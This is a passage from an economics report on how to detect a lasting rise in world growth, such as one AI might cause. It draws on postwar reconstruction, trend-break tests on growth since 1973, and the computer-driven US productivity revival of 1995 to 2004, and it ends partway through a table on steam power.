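Countries with little to rebuild also grew quickly. *A Quantitative Exploration of the Golden Age of European Growth* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Pintea, 2008) reports that output per person rose by about 3 percent a year in Sweden and Denmark, where the war destroyed little capital. The leading economies have averaged roughly 2 percent since 1900. Between 1948 and 1973 the rate was 5.8 percent in West Germany, 5.0 percent in Italy and 4.4 percent in France, but only 3.7 percent in the Netherlands and 3.6 percent in Belgium. Measured against Sweden and Denmark, this leaves nearly three points of extra growth to explain in West Germany and little more than half a point in Belgium.

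Total output in Latin America, which the war hardly touched, grew by slightly more than 5 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, according to Maddison's figures. Population growth accounts for about half of that.

Another cause was catch-up with the United States, which came out of the war with the most productive industry in the world. European and Japanese firms could copy American machines and methods rather than invent them. Unlike recovery, catch-up growth can take a country far above its old trend, but it too is temporary.

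Catch-up doesn't explain the whole boom either. Kelly reports that after Eichengreen subtracted the growth one would expect from Europe's income gap with the leader, Europe's growth from 1950 to 1973 was still 50 percent faster than it later became. Eichengreen pointed to investment, which was almost twice as high relative to output as in earlier or later periods. Catch-up is also far from automatic. De Long found that, among 22 countries that had seemed ready to industrialize in 1870, the poorer ones had not, on the whole, gained on the richer ones over the following century.

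Europe also had many workers on small, unproductive farms. In Italy, agriculture's share of the population fell from 42 percent in 1948 to 17 percent in 1973, and in France from 36 to 12 percent, according to Alvarez-Cuadrado and Pintea. In Britain, farming employed only 5 percent of workers in 1948. When a worker moves from a farm that can produce almost as much without them to a factory, national output rises even if neither the farm nor the factory improves its methods. Peter Temin estimated that the difference in farm employment between Britain and Germany in 1950 explained more than half of the difference in their growth from 1955 to 1975. Jonathan Temple, using growth accounting, found a much smaller direct effect, between a twentieth and a seventh of the growth in European output per worker in the early postwar years.

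Growth in the United States is the best guide to whether technology was advancing faster. In Maddison's figures, American output per person grew by about 2.5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, compared with an average of 1.7 percent since 1820. That increase was small compared with the growth of Germany or Japan.

### Separating recovery from other causes

Countries that had suffered the most damage often had a lot of American technology to adopt and a lot of farm workers to move. A regression can separate such causes by comparing many countries that had different amounts of each. Dumke (1990), in *Reassessing the Wirtschaftswunder*, did this for 16 rich countries, explaining each one's average growth per person from 1950 to 1980 by three things:

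- output in 1950, which shows how much room a country had to catch up
- the change in output between 1938 and 1948, which measures the setback from the war
- the share of workers in farming in 1960

All three helped to explain why some countries grew faster than others, and Dumke judged them about equally important. But reconstruction added only 0.15 percentage points a year to the group's average growth, compared with 0.69 points for the movement of labor out of farming. In Germany, reconstruction added roughly one point a year up to 1970, so an effect can evidently be large in the countries that suffered most and very small in the average.

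Dumke measured the setback against output in 1938. If Jánossy is right, this understates the setback, because output would have kept rising after 1938 had there been no war. In *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth*, Vonyó (2008) instead measured how far output per person in 1948 fell short of a trend drawn through the peaks of 1920 to 1938. Vonyó also followed the same countries through several periods, which made it possible to control for lasting differences between them, such as levels of education.

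By this measure, reconstruction explained most of the growth of the main Western industrial countries in the 1950s and 1960s, and the boom ended when reconstruction was complete. In poorer members of the group, rapid growth from the late 1950s came mainly from workers moving into modern industries.

The result depends heavily on where the trend starts. When Kelly repeated the analysis with a trend from 1870 to 1914, the farm share became the most important variable and the finding reversed. This was not an exact replication, because the original dataset was no longer available and Kelly had to rebuild it. But the German figures show the same problem. A trend line from 1920, when Germany was still suffering from the First World War, to 1938 rises by 3.3 percent a year, and output in 1973 was still 22 percent below it. So Germany either finished recovering in 1961 or was still recovering in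 1973, depending on which earlier period counts as normal.

Alvarez-Cuadrado and Pintea built a mathematical model of the damaged economies of West Germany, Italy, France, the Netherlands and Belgium, rather than drawing a trend through past output. They started the model with too little capital and too many farm workers, and added Marshall Plan aid (American help for European rebuilding) and falling tariffs. They then removed one cause at a time to see how much growth disappeared.

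In the 1950s, reconstruction and the movement out of farming together accounted for almost three percentage points of growth a year. In the 1960s, reconstruction contributed less than half a point, while the movement out of farming still contributed nearly one. Marshall Plan aid never added more than a quarter of a point directly. The correlation between simulated and real growth rates was 0.93, but it fell to 0.4 once their shared downward trend was removed. How growth is divided among these causes also depends on the assumption that the war had left a large shortage of capital, which is doubtful for German industry.

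### How much of the world's boom was recovery

Milionis and Vonyó estimated the effect of reconstruction on world growth in a 2015 paper, whose abstract Jayakumar (2016) reproduces in *Rethinking the Post-WW II Golden Age of Economic Growth*. They used instrumental variables to look for differences in war damage unrelated to other causes of later growth. They concluded that reconstruction raised growth until the mid-1970s, and that without it, world growth from 1950 to 1975 would have been 40 percent lower on average and only slightly faster than in the following 25 years. If the 40 percent refers to growth per person, which was nearly 3 percent a year, reconstruction contributed about 1.2 percentage points.

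Recovery would account for about a quarter of the postwar rise in world growth, by a rough calculation from Maddison's figures. World output per person grew by 1.3 percent a year between 1870 and 1913, then by only 0.88 percent until 1950, which left it about 14 percent below its earlier path. Closing that gap by 1973 would have added about 0.7 points a year to growth. Total world growth was 2.8 points higher in 1950–1973 than in 1870–1913. Faster population growth accounts for about 1.1 of those points and recovery for 0.7, leaving about one point for catch-up, the movement out of farming and new technology. Recovery's share would be larger if we assumed a steeper prewar trend.

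The boom was therefore partly a recovery and partly something new, and the two overlapped for many years. World output in 1950 was already above its prewar level, so the prior-peak rule would have removed none of the recovery from the world figures. If growth surged in the years after a deep slump or a major war, AI's share of the extra growth would have to be estimated using more than one plausible trend.

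## The steadier decades, 1973 to 2019: average, spread and breaks in trend

Measured at market exchange rates, world output grew by 5.2 percent a year between 1961 and 1973 and by 3.1 percent a year between 1974 and 2019. Every decade from the 1980s to the 2010s averaged close to 3 percent. These steadier decades are the usual baseline for judging later growth. They also provide enough yearly data to work out how large and how long a rise must be to distinguish it from a run of good years.

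### Average growth and its spread

The World Bank columns in the table below combine growth in output per person (FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*) with population growth (FRED's *Population Growth for World*). FRED is the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and its output figures come from the World Bank's April 2026 update. The IMF columns use PPP weights, start in 1980 and come from Statista's *Growth of the global gross domestic product (GDP)* (2024). The standard deviation measures how far yearly growth rates typically lie from their average. If growth followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of years would fall within one standard deviation of the average.

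| Period | World Bank average, % | World Bank standard deviation | IMF average, % | IMF standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–69 | 5.3 | 0.9 | – | – |
| 1970–79 | 4.0 | 1.7 | – | – |
| 1980–89 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 1990–99 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| 2000–09 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 2010–19 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 1990–2019 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The familiar "three to four percent" fits the IMF series better than the World Bank series, because the IMF's PPP weights count fast-growing poorer countries more heavily. Every IMF decade average is in that range, and growth was above 3 percent in 22 of the 30 years from 1990 to 2019. In the World Bank series, the 30-year average is at the bottom of the range, and growth was below 3 percent in 13 of those years.

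The World Bank averages have changed little with revision. An earlier edition, which Worldometer reproduces, has the same figures to one decimal place for every decade from the 1970s on. A change of base year can matter more. According to the World Bank's notes, as reproduced by Our World in Data, new base-year prices change each country's weight, so world growth rates from editions with different base years are not comparable.

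Even two series that use market exchange rates can disagree. For 2008 to 2017, the World Bank figures average 2.7 percent, while the IMF gives 2.4 percent. The World Bank converts every year's output at 2015 exchange rates, which probably gives China's earlier output more weight than the exchange rates of the time would.

Average growth also depends on the choice of start and end years. MacroScan's *World Economy* warns that a decade that begins in a slump will show exaggerated growth. The 2010s are a mild example, since they begin with the rebound from the 2009 recession. Excluding 2010 lowers the decade's average from 3.2 to 3.0 percent, and excluding 2009 raises the previous decade's average from 3.0 to 3.5 percent. Leaving out both years therefore turns a slight acceleration between the two decades into a slowdown.

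### Why the world rate is steadier than national rates

In 2019 Venezuela's economy shrank by 27.7 percent and Libya's by 11.2 percent, according to the IMF, while Rwanda's grew by 9.3 percent and Ethiopia's by 9.0 percent. World growth was 3.0 percent. A bad harvest or a civil war in one country usually has little to do with events in another, so national shocks often cancel out in the world average.

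How much they cancel depends on how closely countries move together. Suppose the world has *N* economies of equal size, each with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two of them is *r*. The standard deviation of world growth is then

σ × √(1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*) × *r*)

If growth in each of 25 economies had a standard deviation of 3 points and the countries were unrelated, world growth would have a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. A correlation of 0.15 between countries raises that to about 1.3 points, close to the real figure. Adding more countries could not lower it below about 1.2 points, because averaging can't remove shocks that hit everyone.

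Cancellation explains why growth varies little from year to year, but its average stayed the same for four decades in good part because China's rise offset a long slowdown in rich countries. Output per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew by about 4 percent a year between 1960 and 1969, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for OECD Members*. Output per person in the advanced economies, a similar group, grew by 0.8 percent a year from 2008 to 2017, according to the IMF.

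China's economy grew by 8.3 percent a year over the same ten years. If its share of world output had stayed at the IMF's 2007 estimate of 10.9 percent, China would have contributed 0.9 points of the 3.3 percent average world growth at PPP. Its actual contribution was larger because its share kept rising. Emerging and developing economies as a whole grew by 5.0 percent a year and advanced economies by 1.3 percent, which implies that the poorer group contributed about 2.7 of the 3.3 points.

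The average stayed flat because two large changes happened to offset each other. They may not continue to do so, and the IMF projects that China's growth will slow to 3.3 percent by 2031.

### The 2009 recession and the bell curve

World output fell by 1.3 percent in 2009, after a banking crisis in the United States and Europe. This was the only yearly fall in the World Bank series between 1961 and 2019. With PPP weights the fall was only 0.1 percent, because China and several other large, poorer economies kept growing. Early estimates were worse, with IMF figures from 2010, available in DBnomics' *World*, showing a fall of 2.0 percent at market exchange rates.

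Growth of −1.3 percent in 2009 was 4.3 points below the average for 1990 to 2019, or more than three and a half standard deviations. If growth followed a bell curve, a year that bad would come about once in 7,600 years, yet one occurred in this 30-year sample. The calculation also understates how rare such a year would be under a bell curve, because 2009 itself inflates the standard deviation. Without that year, the standard deviation falls from 1.2 to 0.9 points, and 2009 is about five standard deviations below the average of the other years.

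The bell curve is a poor fit here because it describes the sum of many small, unrelated shocks, and in 2009 credit and trade collapsed in most countries at once. If the correlation in the earlier example rose from 0.15 to 0.6 during a crisis, the standard deviation of world growth would nearly double, to 2.4 points. The standard deviation from calm years is therefore a poor guide to how bad a crisis year can be.

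Since 1980, large departures from the average have mostly been downward. In 30 draws from a bell curve with the same average and spread, the highest would typically be around 5.4 percent. The highest actual rate between 1990 and 2019 was 4.5 percent, in 2000, and the next highest came in 2010, a rebound year. So 5.5 percent growth in a year that did not follow a slump would be more surprising than the standard deviation alone suggests. After a deep slump it would be much less surprising, as the rebound of 2021 showed.

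### Testing for a break after 1973

A recession is a temporary departure from the trend, but the slowdown after 1973 lasted. Economists call a lasting change in the trend growth rate a trend break and have three main ways to look for one.

The simplest test for a break in trend is to choose a date in advance and compare growth before and after it. The standard version is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. Average growth after 1973 was 2.1 points lower than from 1961 to 1973. Based on the yearly variation within each period, that difference has a standard error of 0.38 points, so it is more than five times as large as chance would usually produce. Economists often state the result as an *F* statistic, which here is the square of that ratio, about 31, compared with a threshold of about 4 at the 5 percent level.

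Researchers test 1973 because they have already seen growth fall after it, which weakens the test. Even in a series with no break, someone who tried every date would find one where the averages before and after it differed by a fair amount.

A search for an unknown date allows for this by requiring stronger evidence. The researcher splits the series at each possible year, leaving a minimum number of years on either side, and measures how far each year's growth rate lies from the average of its own period. The best date minimizes the sum of the squared distances. For the World Bank series from 1961 to 2019, the results near the best date are as follows.

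| Last year of the first period | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|
| No break | 129 |
| 1972 | 93 |
| 1973 | 84 |
| 1974 | 92 |
| 1979 | 97 |

The search picks 1973 even though no one specified that year in advance. Because the search tries many dates, the *F* statistic has to exceed about 8.6 rather than 4, and it is 31. It would still exceed the threshold if allowing for correlation between neighboring years cut it in half.

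Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to series with several breaks. One way to use it is to find the most convincing break, then search the periods before and after it for another, and stop when no remaining date passes the test. In the world figures from 1974 to 2019, the largest *F* statistic for a second break is only about 1.3. Neither the financial crisis nor the American productivity revival after 1995 shows up as a lasting change in average world growth. The test could still have missed a change, because a half-point change would be hard to find in 46 years of data, and two changes in opposite directions could cancel, as those in China and the rich countries did.

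### Watching new data as they arrive

Both tests look back over a finished series. To spot a break while it is happening, statisticians can keep a running total of how far growth departs from its old average, called a cumulative sum. E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 for quality control in factories. To detect a fall from the average of 5.2 percent before 1974, one would calculate each year

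new total = old total + (5.2 − growth) − 0.5

and reset the total to zero whenever it became negative. The half-point subtracted each year stops small shortfalls from adding up. An alarm sounds when the total passes a chosen threshold, such as 5.

Growth was 2.0 percent in 1974, which raised the total from zero to 2.7. In 1975 growth fell to 0.6 percent and the total reached 6.8, so the alarm would have sounded in the second year. Growth recovered to 5.2 percent in 1976 but then ran at about 4 percent for three years, and the total kept climbing.

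The same procedure, however, does not signal a break in 2009. With the 1990 to 2007 average of 3.2 percent as the baseline, the total reaches 4.7 in 2009, just short of the threshold. It then falls as growth recovers, returning to zero by 2018. A threshold of 4 would have produced a false alarm. Lower thresholds detect real breaks sooner but misclassify more recessions as breaks.

An alarm also doesn't show whether growth has changed for good. By the end of 1979, growth in the four years since the slump had averaged 4.3 percent, 0.8 percentage points below the average before 1974. With so few years on each side of the slump, that difference is too small to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. A careful observer at the time could have been sure that 1974 and 1975 were bad years without knowing that the trend had changed. The weak growth of the early 1980s made the evidence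 for a change much stronger. Someone watching for a surge would face the same problem if the first sign were two exceptional years followed by merely good ones.

Finding a break in trend doesn't reveal its cause. Three possible causes fit the date of this one: the price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, the postwar system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed shortly before, and Western Europe and Japan were running out of American methods to copy. Most of the slowdown was in output per person, which grew 3.1 percent a year between 1960 and 1973 but 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 2019. That accounts for 1.6 points of the 2.1-point slowdown. Population growth, which slowed gradually, accounts for the remaining half point.

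### Whether lost output comes back

How to read a fast year after a slump depends on whether slumps do permanent damage. There are two simple models. In the first, output follows a steady trend, and a shock pushes it away only for a while:

log output = starting level + *b* × years elapsed + temporary deviation

In the second, each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

log output = last year's log output + *b* + shock

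In both models, *b* is the normal growth rate. Suppose a recession leaves output 4 percent below its path. In the first model, growth must later run above normal until output has made up the 4 percent. In the second, growth returns to its normal rate and output stays 4 percent below its old path forever. Economists call the second model a unit root process.

Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested the two models in 1982 on 14 long American series, including output, prices and wages. They could not reject the second model for any series except unemployment. Their paper persuaded many economists that most shocks to output are permanent, and that what looks like a trend is largely an accumulation of past shocks.

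Perron argued in 1989 that the test had given misleading results because it did not allow for breaks in the trend. If output follows a steady trend that bends once, a single straight line will fit the whole period poorly, and output will stay above or below it for decades at a time. Those long departures look like lasting shocks in the test, even though they come from fitting the wrong line. Perron allowed for a drop in the level of output after the 1929 crash and a slower trend after 1973, and could then reject permanent shocks for most of the series. On this view, nearly all recessions are temporary, and only those two events had lasting effects.

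Critics replied that Perron had chosen the break dates after looking at the data. In 1992, Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews used a test that selects the date as part of the procedure. The evidence against permanent shocks became weaker for many of the series but stronger for several, including one of the output series. The disagreement has never been fully resolved, because a trend that breaks often enough looks just like a series in which every shock is permanent.

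World output since 2009 fits neither model neatly. In 2009 it was 5.4 percent below the path it would have followed had growth continued at its 1990–2007 pace. It grew by 4.5 percent in 2010 but by only 3.0 percent a year from 2011 to 2019, and in 2019 it was still 5.6 percent below that path. Population growth had also slowed, however, so total output makes the damage look more permanent than output per person does. The gap between output per person and its own earlier path narrowed by nearly half, from 5.1 percent in 2009 to 2.8 percent in 2019.

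These results matter most for interpreting fast growth after a slump. Someone who assumes a full recovery will expect several years of fast growth and may mistake a real acceleration for part of the recovery, while someone who assumes the losses are permanent will see any fast growth as new. The experience after 2009 suggests expecting one strong year and little catch-up growth after that, but it is a single case, and the recovery from the Second World War took far longer.

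### How long a rise takes to detect

Suppose growth has averaged 3 percent with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, and then the average rises permanently. One exceptional year may not prove the rise, but averaging several years reduces the influence of chance. If each year's deviation is independent of the others, the standard deviation of an *n*-year average is 1.2/√*n* points.

A one-sided 5 percent test has a 5 percent chance of indicating a rise when there hasn't been one. To indicate a rise, average growth must exceed the baseline by 1.645 times the average's standard deviation. The threshold is 5.0 percent growth for a single year and about 3.7 percent for a nine-year average.

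The test should also have a good chance of catching a real rise, which statisticians call its power. For 80 percent power, the true rise must exceed the threshold by another 0.842 standard deviations. Putting the two requirements together, a rise of *d* points takes

*n* = (2.487 × 1.2 / *d*)² years

to detect. That comes to 8.9 years for a rise of one point, 2.2 years for two points and just under one year for three. Since world figures are yearly, these round up to nine, three and one. Because *d* is squared, a rise half as large takes four times as long to detect.

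These times are calculated as if the baseline were known exactly and good and bad years came in random order. But the baseline of 3.0 percent is an average estimated from 30 years, with a standard error of about 0.22 points. The order was not random between 1990 and 2008 either, since the correlation between one year's growth and the next was about 0.35. When years are correlated in this way, each new figure adds less information.

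| Lasting rise in growth | Years needed: independent years, known baseline | Years needed: independent years, estimated baseline | Years needed: correlated years, estimated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 | never | never |
| 1 point | 9 | 13 | 46 |
| 2 points | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 points | 1 | 2 | 2 |

"Never" means that the test can't reach 80 percent power no matter how long researchers wait, because the old average would still be uncertain even if they knew the new one exactly. If each year's growth is independent of the others, the chance of detecting a rise of half a percentage point would level off at about 74 percent.

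The figure of 46 years is pessimistic. Over 1990 to 2019 as a whole, the correlation was only about 0.12, because the 2010 rebound came right after the worst year. At that correlation, a one-point rise takes about 18 years to detect against an estimated baseline. The right number is hard to know because it depends so heavily on one recession.

The standard deviation is just as uncertain. It was 0.5 in the calm 2010s, and at that level researchers would need about two years to detect a one-point rise in growth. At the previous decade's 1.9, they would need more than twenty. Researchers who base their test only on the 2010s will find surges quickly, but many of those surges won't be real.

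A gradual acceleration is harder to detect than a sudden one of the same final size. If growth rose by a quarter of a percentage point each year, average growth since the rise began would take about eight years to stand out, even if the baseline were known and each year's growth were independent of the others. By then growth would be two points higher, whereas a sudden two-point jump would take only three years to detect.

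Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If someone checks each new yearly figure against the 5.0 percent threshold and announces a surge the first time growth exceeds it, the chance of a false announcement over ten ordinary years is about 40 percent, assuming growth follows a bell curve. The cumulative sum is better suited to repeated checks because its threshold can be set to allow for them. With a standard deviation of one point, a known baseline and independent years, the settings used above would give a false alarm about once in 900 years, but they would take about ten years to detect a lasting change of one point.

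If growth jumped from 3 to 10 percent, it would be almost six standard deviations above the average, and a single year would be enough to rule out ordinary variation, though not a recovery from a downturn. Increases of half a percentage point to one point are harder to confirm. They would make a great difference to incomes over several decades but could remain unproven in the world figures for most of that time.

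The baseline may also be falling. An IMF analysis carried by the data site Voronoi found that world growth, with booms and slumps removed, has slowed steadily since the financial crisis. Without changes in policy and help from new technologies, it could be about a percentage point below its 2000–2019 average by the end of the 2020s. That average was 3.8 percent at PPP, so growth would be about 2.8 percent. If AI then added a percentage point, growth would return to 3.8 percent, and comparing it with the old average would show no change.

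## Computers and the productivity revival of 1995 to 2004

*Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) reports that output per hour of work in American business grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995 and by about 3 percent a year after that. The faster growth lasted until about 2004. Many economists credited computers while it was under way, and others used the same data to dispute this. The surge is the best-documented case of people tracing faster growth to a technology as it happened.

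### Growth accounting

Growth accounting goes a step further than a break test by splitting output growth into parts. It starts from a simple description of production:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*a* × *L*^(1−*a*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labor and *A* is total factor productivity (TFP), which covers everything else, from better methods to measurement errors. If capital rises by 1 percent, output rises by *a* percent. Taking logarithms and comparing one year with the next gives

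output growth = *a* × capital growth + (1 − *a*) × labor growth + TFP growth

Nobody observes *a* directly. But if firms compete, and buy capital and labor until the last unit of each only just pays for itself, *a* equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1 − *a* equals labor's share. Statisticians can estimate both shares and the growth of output, capital and labor, then calculate TFP growth as the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labor.

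*Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000) applied the method to the private US economy. From 1995 to 1998, output grew by 4.73 percent a year, capital by 4.94 percent and labor by 2.81 percent. Capital, which here includes household durable goods such as cars, earned about 44 percent of income, so it contributed 0.44 × 4.94 = 2.17 points of growth. Labor contributed 0.56 × 2.81 = 1.57 points, which leaves 0.99 points for TFP.

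| Points of growth a year | 1990–95 | 1995–98 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.20 | 2.17 | +0.97 |
| Labor | 1.18 | 1.57 | +0.39 |
| TFP | 0.36 | 0.99 | +0.63 |
| Output growth | 2.74 | 4.73 | +1.99 |

About half of the two-point rise in output growth came from total hours worked, which grew by 2.4 percent a year instead of 1.4 percent as unemployment fell. The debate was about the other half, a one-point rise in the growth of output per hour, because an increase in hours isn't evidence of a new technology. More capital per hour accounted for 0.49 points of the rise in output per hour growth, and TFP for 0.63. Slower improvement in workers' skills subtracted 0.12 points, because employers had already hired most of the qualified people available.

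### How computers enter the accounts

Computers can raise output per hour in three ways:

- **Production.** When manufacturers get more computing power from the same labor and materials, TFP rises in their industry. National TFP rises too, in proportion to the industry's size.
- **Investment.** As computers become cheaper, other firms buy more of them, so each hour of work has more equipment behind it. Economists call this capital deepening. It raises output per hour but not TFP, because the accounts already credit the extra capital.
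- **Spillovers.** If firms that use computers also find better ways to organize their work, they may gain more than the accounts credit to the machines. TFP then rises among users.

To estimate how much investment in computers adds to economic growth, economists multiply the growth of the computer stock by the share of income that computers earn. No one publishes that share, so economists estimate it from the return a computer must earn to cover its loss of value and yield a normal profit. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) put the required return on a personal computer in 1997 at 68 percent a year, made up of 4 percent for a normal profit, 30 percent for depreciation and 34 percent for falling prices. Even with such high returns, computer hardware earned only 1.4 percent of income in the early 1990s, so the 17 percent annual growth in its stock added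 only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to economic growth.

Economists can infer productivity in making computers from prices. If chip prices fall sharply while chipmakers' input costs hold steady, the chipmakers must be getting more efficient, or they would go out of business. Jorgenson and Stiroh report that computer prices fell 15 percent a year from 1990 to 1995 and 28 percent a year from 1995 to 1998. Weak demand could also have pushed prices down, but it would have reduced profits, and Oliner and Sichel found that the profit margin at Intel, the largest chipmaker, rose from 20 to 25 percent.

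Spillovers are the hardest to measure. Economists usually look for them in the TFP growth of industries that use computers, but that growth also reflects every other influence on efficiency.

### From Solow's paradox to the revival

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Firms had been buying computers for years while productivity growth stayed low, and the puzzle became known as the Solow paradox. Oliner and Sichel argued in 1994 that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to create a real paradox, and that expectations had been unrealistic.

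By early 2000, Oliner and Sichel's estimates were very different. Output per hour had grown about 1.6 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and nearly 2.7 percent a year from 1996 to 1999. They attributed almost half a percentage point of the increase to investment in computers, software and communication equipment, and another quarter of a point to greater efficiency in making computers and the chips inside them. Together these explained about two-thirds of the revival.

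They later revised the estimates and extended them to 2001. Crafts (2003) gives the new figures in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. In these figures, information technology (IT) includes all three kinds of equipment.

| Points of growth in output per hour, a year | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in IT | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Other investment | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
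| TFP in making IT | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Other TFP, including workers' skills | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Between the last two periods, the contributions from making IT and investing in it rose by 0.92 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.89-point increase in productivity growth. Other TFP, where spillovers would appear, fell. Jorgenson and Stiroh also found little sign of spillovers. Finance and other service industries had invested heavily in IT, but their measured productivity was growing slowly. The output of such industries is hard to measure, however.

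The estimates depend on debatable assumptions. For the contribution of computer hardware alone in the late 1990s, Oliner and Sichel got about 0.6 percentage points a year and Karl Whelan more than 0.8, because Whelan assumed that old machines stay fully productive until firms scrap them. Michael Kiley got a negative contribution because he assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's other work, and that during an investment boom this disruption reduces output by more than the existing computers add. Oliner and Sichel thought this exaggerated the disruption from installation, since computer systems need a lot of support even when they are old.

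Even accurate accounts wouldn't show how fast productivity would have grown without computers, because, as Crafts points out, that depends on what else firms would have bought. The net effect of IT was smaller than its contribution in the table if firms bought computers instead of other machines, and larger if computers made other investment more worthwhile.

### Gordon's objection

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, accepted that computer manufacturers had become far more productive but doubted that much else had changed. In *Does the ‘New Economy’ Measure Up to the Great Inventions* (2000), he argued that part of the revival was an ordinary effect of the business cycle. When sales pick up, firms first get more work out of the staff they have. He estimated that total hours rise only about three-quarters as much as output, and with a delay, so output per hour rises faster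 than usual during a boom.

From late 1995 to late 1999, output per hour grew by 2.82 percent a year, 1.35 points faster than its trend from 1972 to 1995. Gordon attributed 0.54 points of the increase to the business cycle and 0.19 to changes in price measurement and workers' skills. He attributed the remaining 0.62 points to computers, with 0.33 coming from investment in them and the rest from productivity gains in making them, which left nothing to credit to spillovers into other industries. In the 88 percent of the economy outside durable manufacturing, trend growth in total factor productivity had slowed.

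The size of the cyclical part depends on how fast the economy could have grown without overheating, which no one could observe. Gordon assumed that unemployment could not stay below 5 percent without pushing up inflation. Assuming 4.5 percent instead would have moved 0.11 percentage points a year from the cycle to the trend. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, describe the reasoning as circular, because an economist who assumes that trend output has sped up will find a smaller boom and so a larger rise in trend productivity. They thought the productivity data were consistent with either a temporary boom or a faster trend.

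The 2001 recession was a better test. If the revival had been mainly cyclical, productivity growth should have collapsed along with the boom, but it stayed fairly strong. Kahn and Rich report that most economists did not accept until then that the faster growth was likely to continue. By that time, industry data also suggested that the revival extended beyond computer manufacturing. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, by Stiroh, describes an emerging consensus that both the production and the use of IT had contributed substantially.

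### The fading after 2004

Output per hour in US business grew 1.9 percentage points a year more slowly in 2004–2015 than in 1995–2004, according to *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (Murray, 2017). The slowdown began several years before the financial crisis, so the crisis can't have started it. The economist John Fernald locates the slowdown in industries that make IT or use it intensively, and describes the slowdown as a return to normal after nearly a decade of exceptional gains (abstract quoted in Equitable Growth's *I Draw a Different Message from John Fernald’s Calculations than He Does*, 2014).

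The gains disappeared in the same industries where economists had found them, which supports the view that IT had caused the revival. Their disappearance also counts against forecasts that they would last. Even after growth had begun to slow, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected that private-sector productivity would grow by about 2.4 percent a year for the next decade. Gordon had written in 2000 that the greatest contributions of computers already lay in the past. Productivity growth stayed strong for another four years, but his assessment fit the decade after that well.

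*The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, concludes that the trend growth rate did not change in the 1990s. The paper fits a model of the whole economy to data from 1964 to 2014, allowing the long-run growth rate of TFP to shift. It finds one break, in the early 1970s, when TFP growth fell by half. It interprets the late 1990s as a temporary period of faster growth that left productivity at a higher level. Even if growth then returns to its old rate, eight years at 3.2 percent instead of 1.5 percent leave output per hour 14 percent higher than it would have been.

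### How long the change took to recognize

Quarterly productivity growth varies so much that a change in its trend is very hard to see. It averaged 2.2 percent a year after the Second World War, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Suppose the trend is either 2.9 or 1.3 percent, as Kahn and Rich estimate, and that growth is normally distributed around it, with each quarter independent of the others. A quarter of 5 percent growth then raises the odds of the faster trend by only about a third. An observer who started from even odds would typically need almost nine years of data to be 95 percent sure which trend was the true one, about as long as the revival lasted.

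Kahn and Rich shortened this delay by adding data on hourly pay and consumption. In standard growth theory, hourly pay and consumption per hour worked should grow at the same long-run rate as output per hour. People have little reason to raise their spending permanently because of a temporary boom, so a lasting rise in all three is more convincing than a rise in productivity alone. In their regime-switching model, the shared trend is always in either a fast or a slow regime, and the model estimates the probability of each at every date. It also uses total hours worked to filter out the business cycle. Adding share prices made the results less reliable because the prices were so volatile.

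With all the data up to 2006, the model dated the switch to faster growth to 1997. Kahn and Rich then reran it with only the figures available each August. The estimated probability that the economy was in the fast-growth regime rose noticeably with the 1998 data and was close to its final value with the 1999 data. So the model took about two years to detect the switch, but Kahn and Rich built it when they already knew that productivity had sped up.

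The model did worse with the slowdown of 2004, which its designers hadn't seen when they built it. In mid-2005 weak growth in pay raised the probability of the slow regime. Statisticians then revised pay upward, the probability fell below 5 percent, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich called the episode a false alarm. But in August 2007 new revisions lowered productivity growth over the previous three years, and the model now dated the return of slow growth to 2004.

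*The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) describes how the uncertainty continued for another four years. Productivity seemed to jump by more than 6 percent in 2009, which made the model's results less certain. Its estimated probability of the slow regime rose from about 0.4 in June 2011 to about 0.9 after the August revisions. Much of the delay came from errors in the first published figures, which a better statistical method could not have corrected.

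### Steam and the productivity J-curve

Computers are a general purpose technology, one that starts out crude, improves a great deal and spreads across the economy. Steam power is an older example, and its effect on growth took much longer to appear. Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to the yearly growth of output per worker in Britain.

| Period | Stationary engines, points a year | Railways, points a year | Total |
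|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

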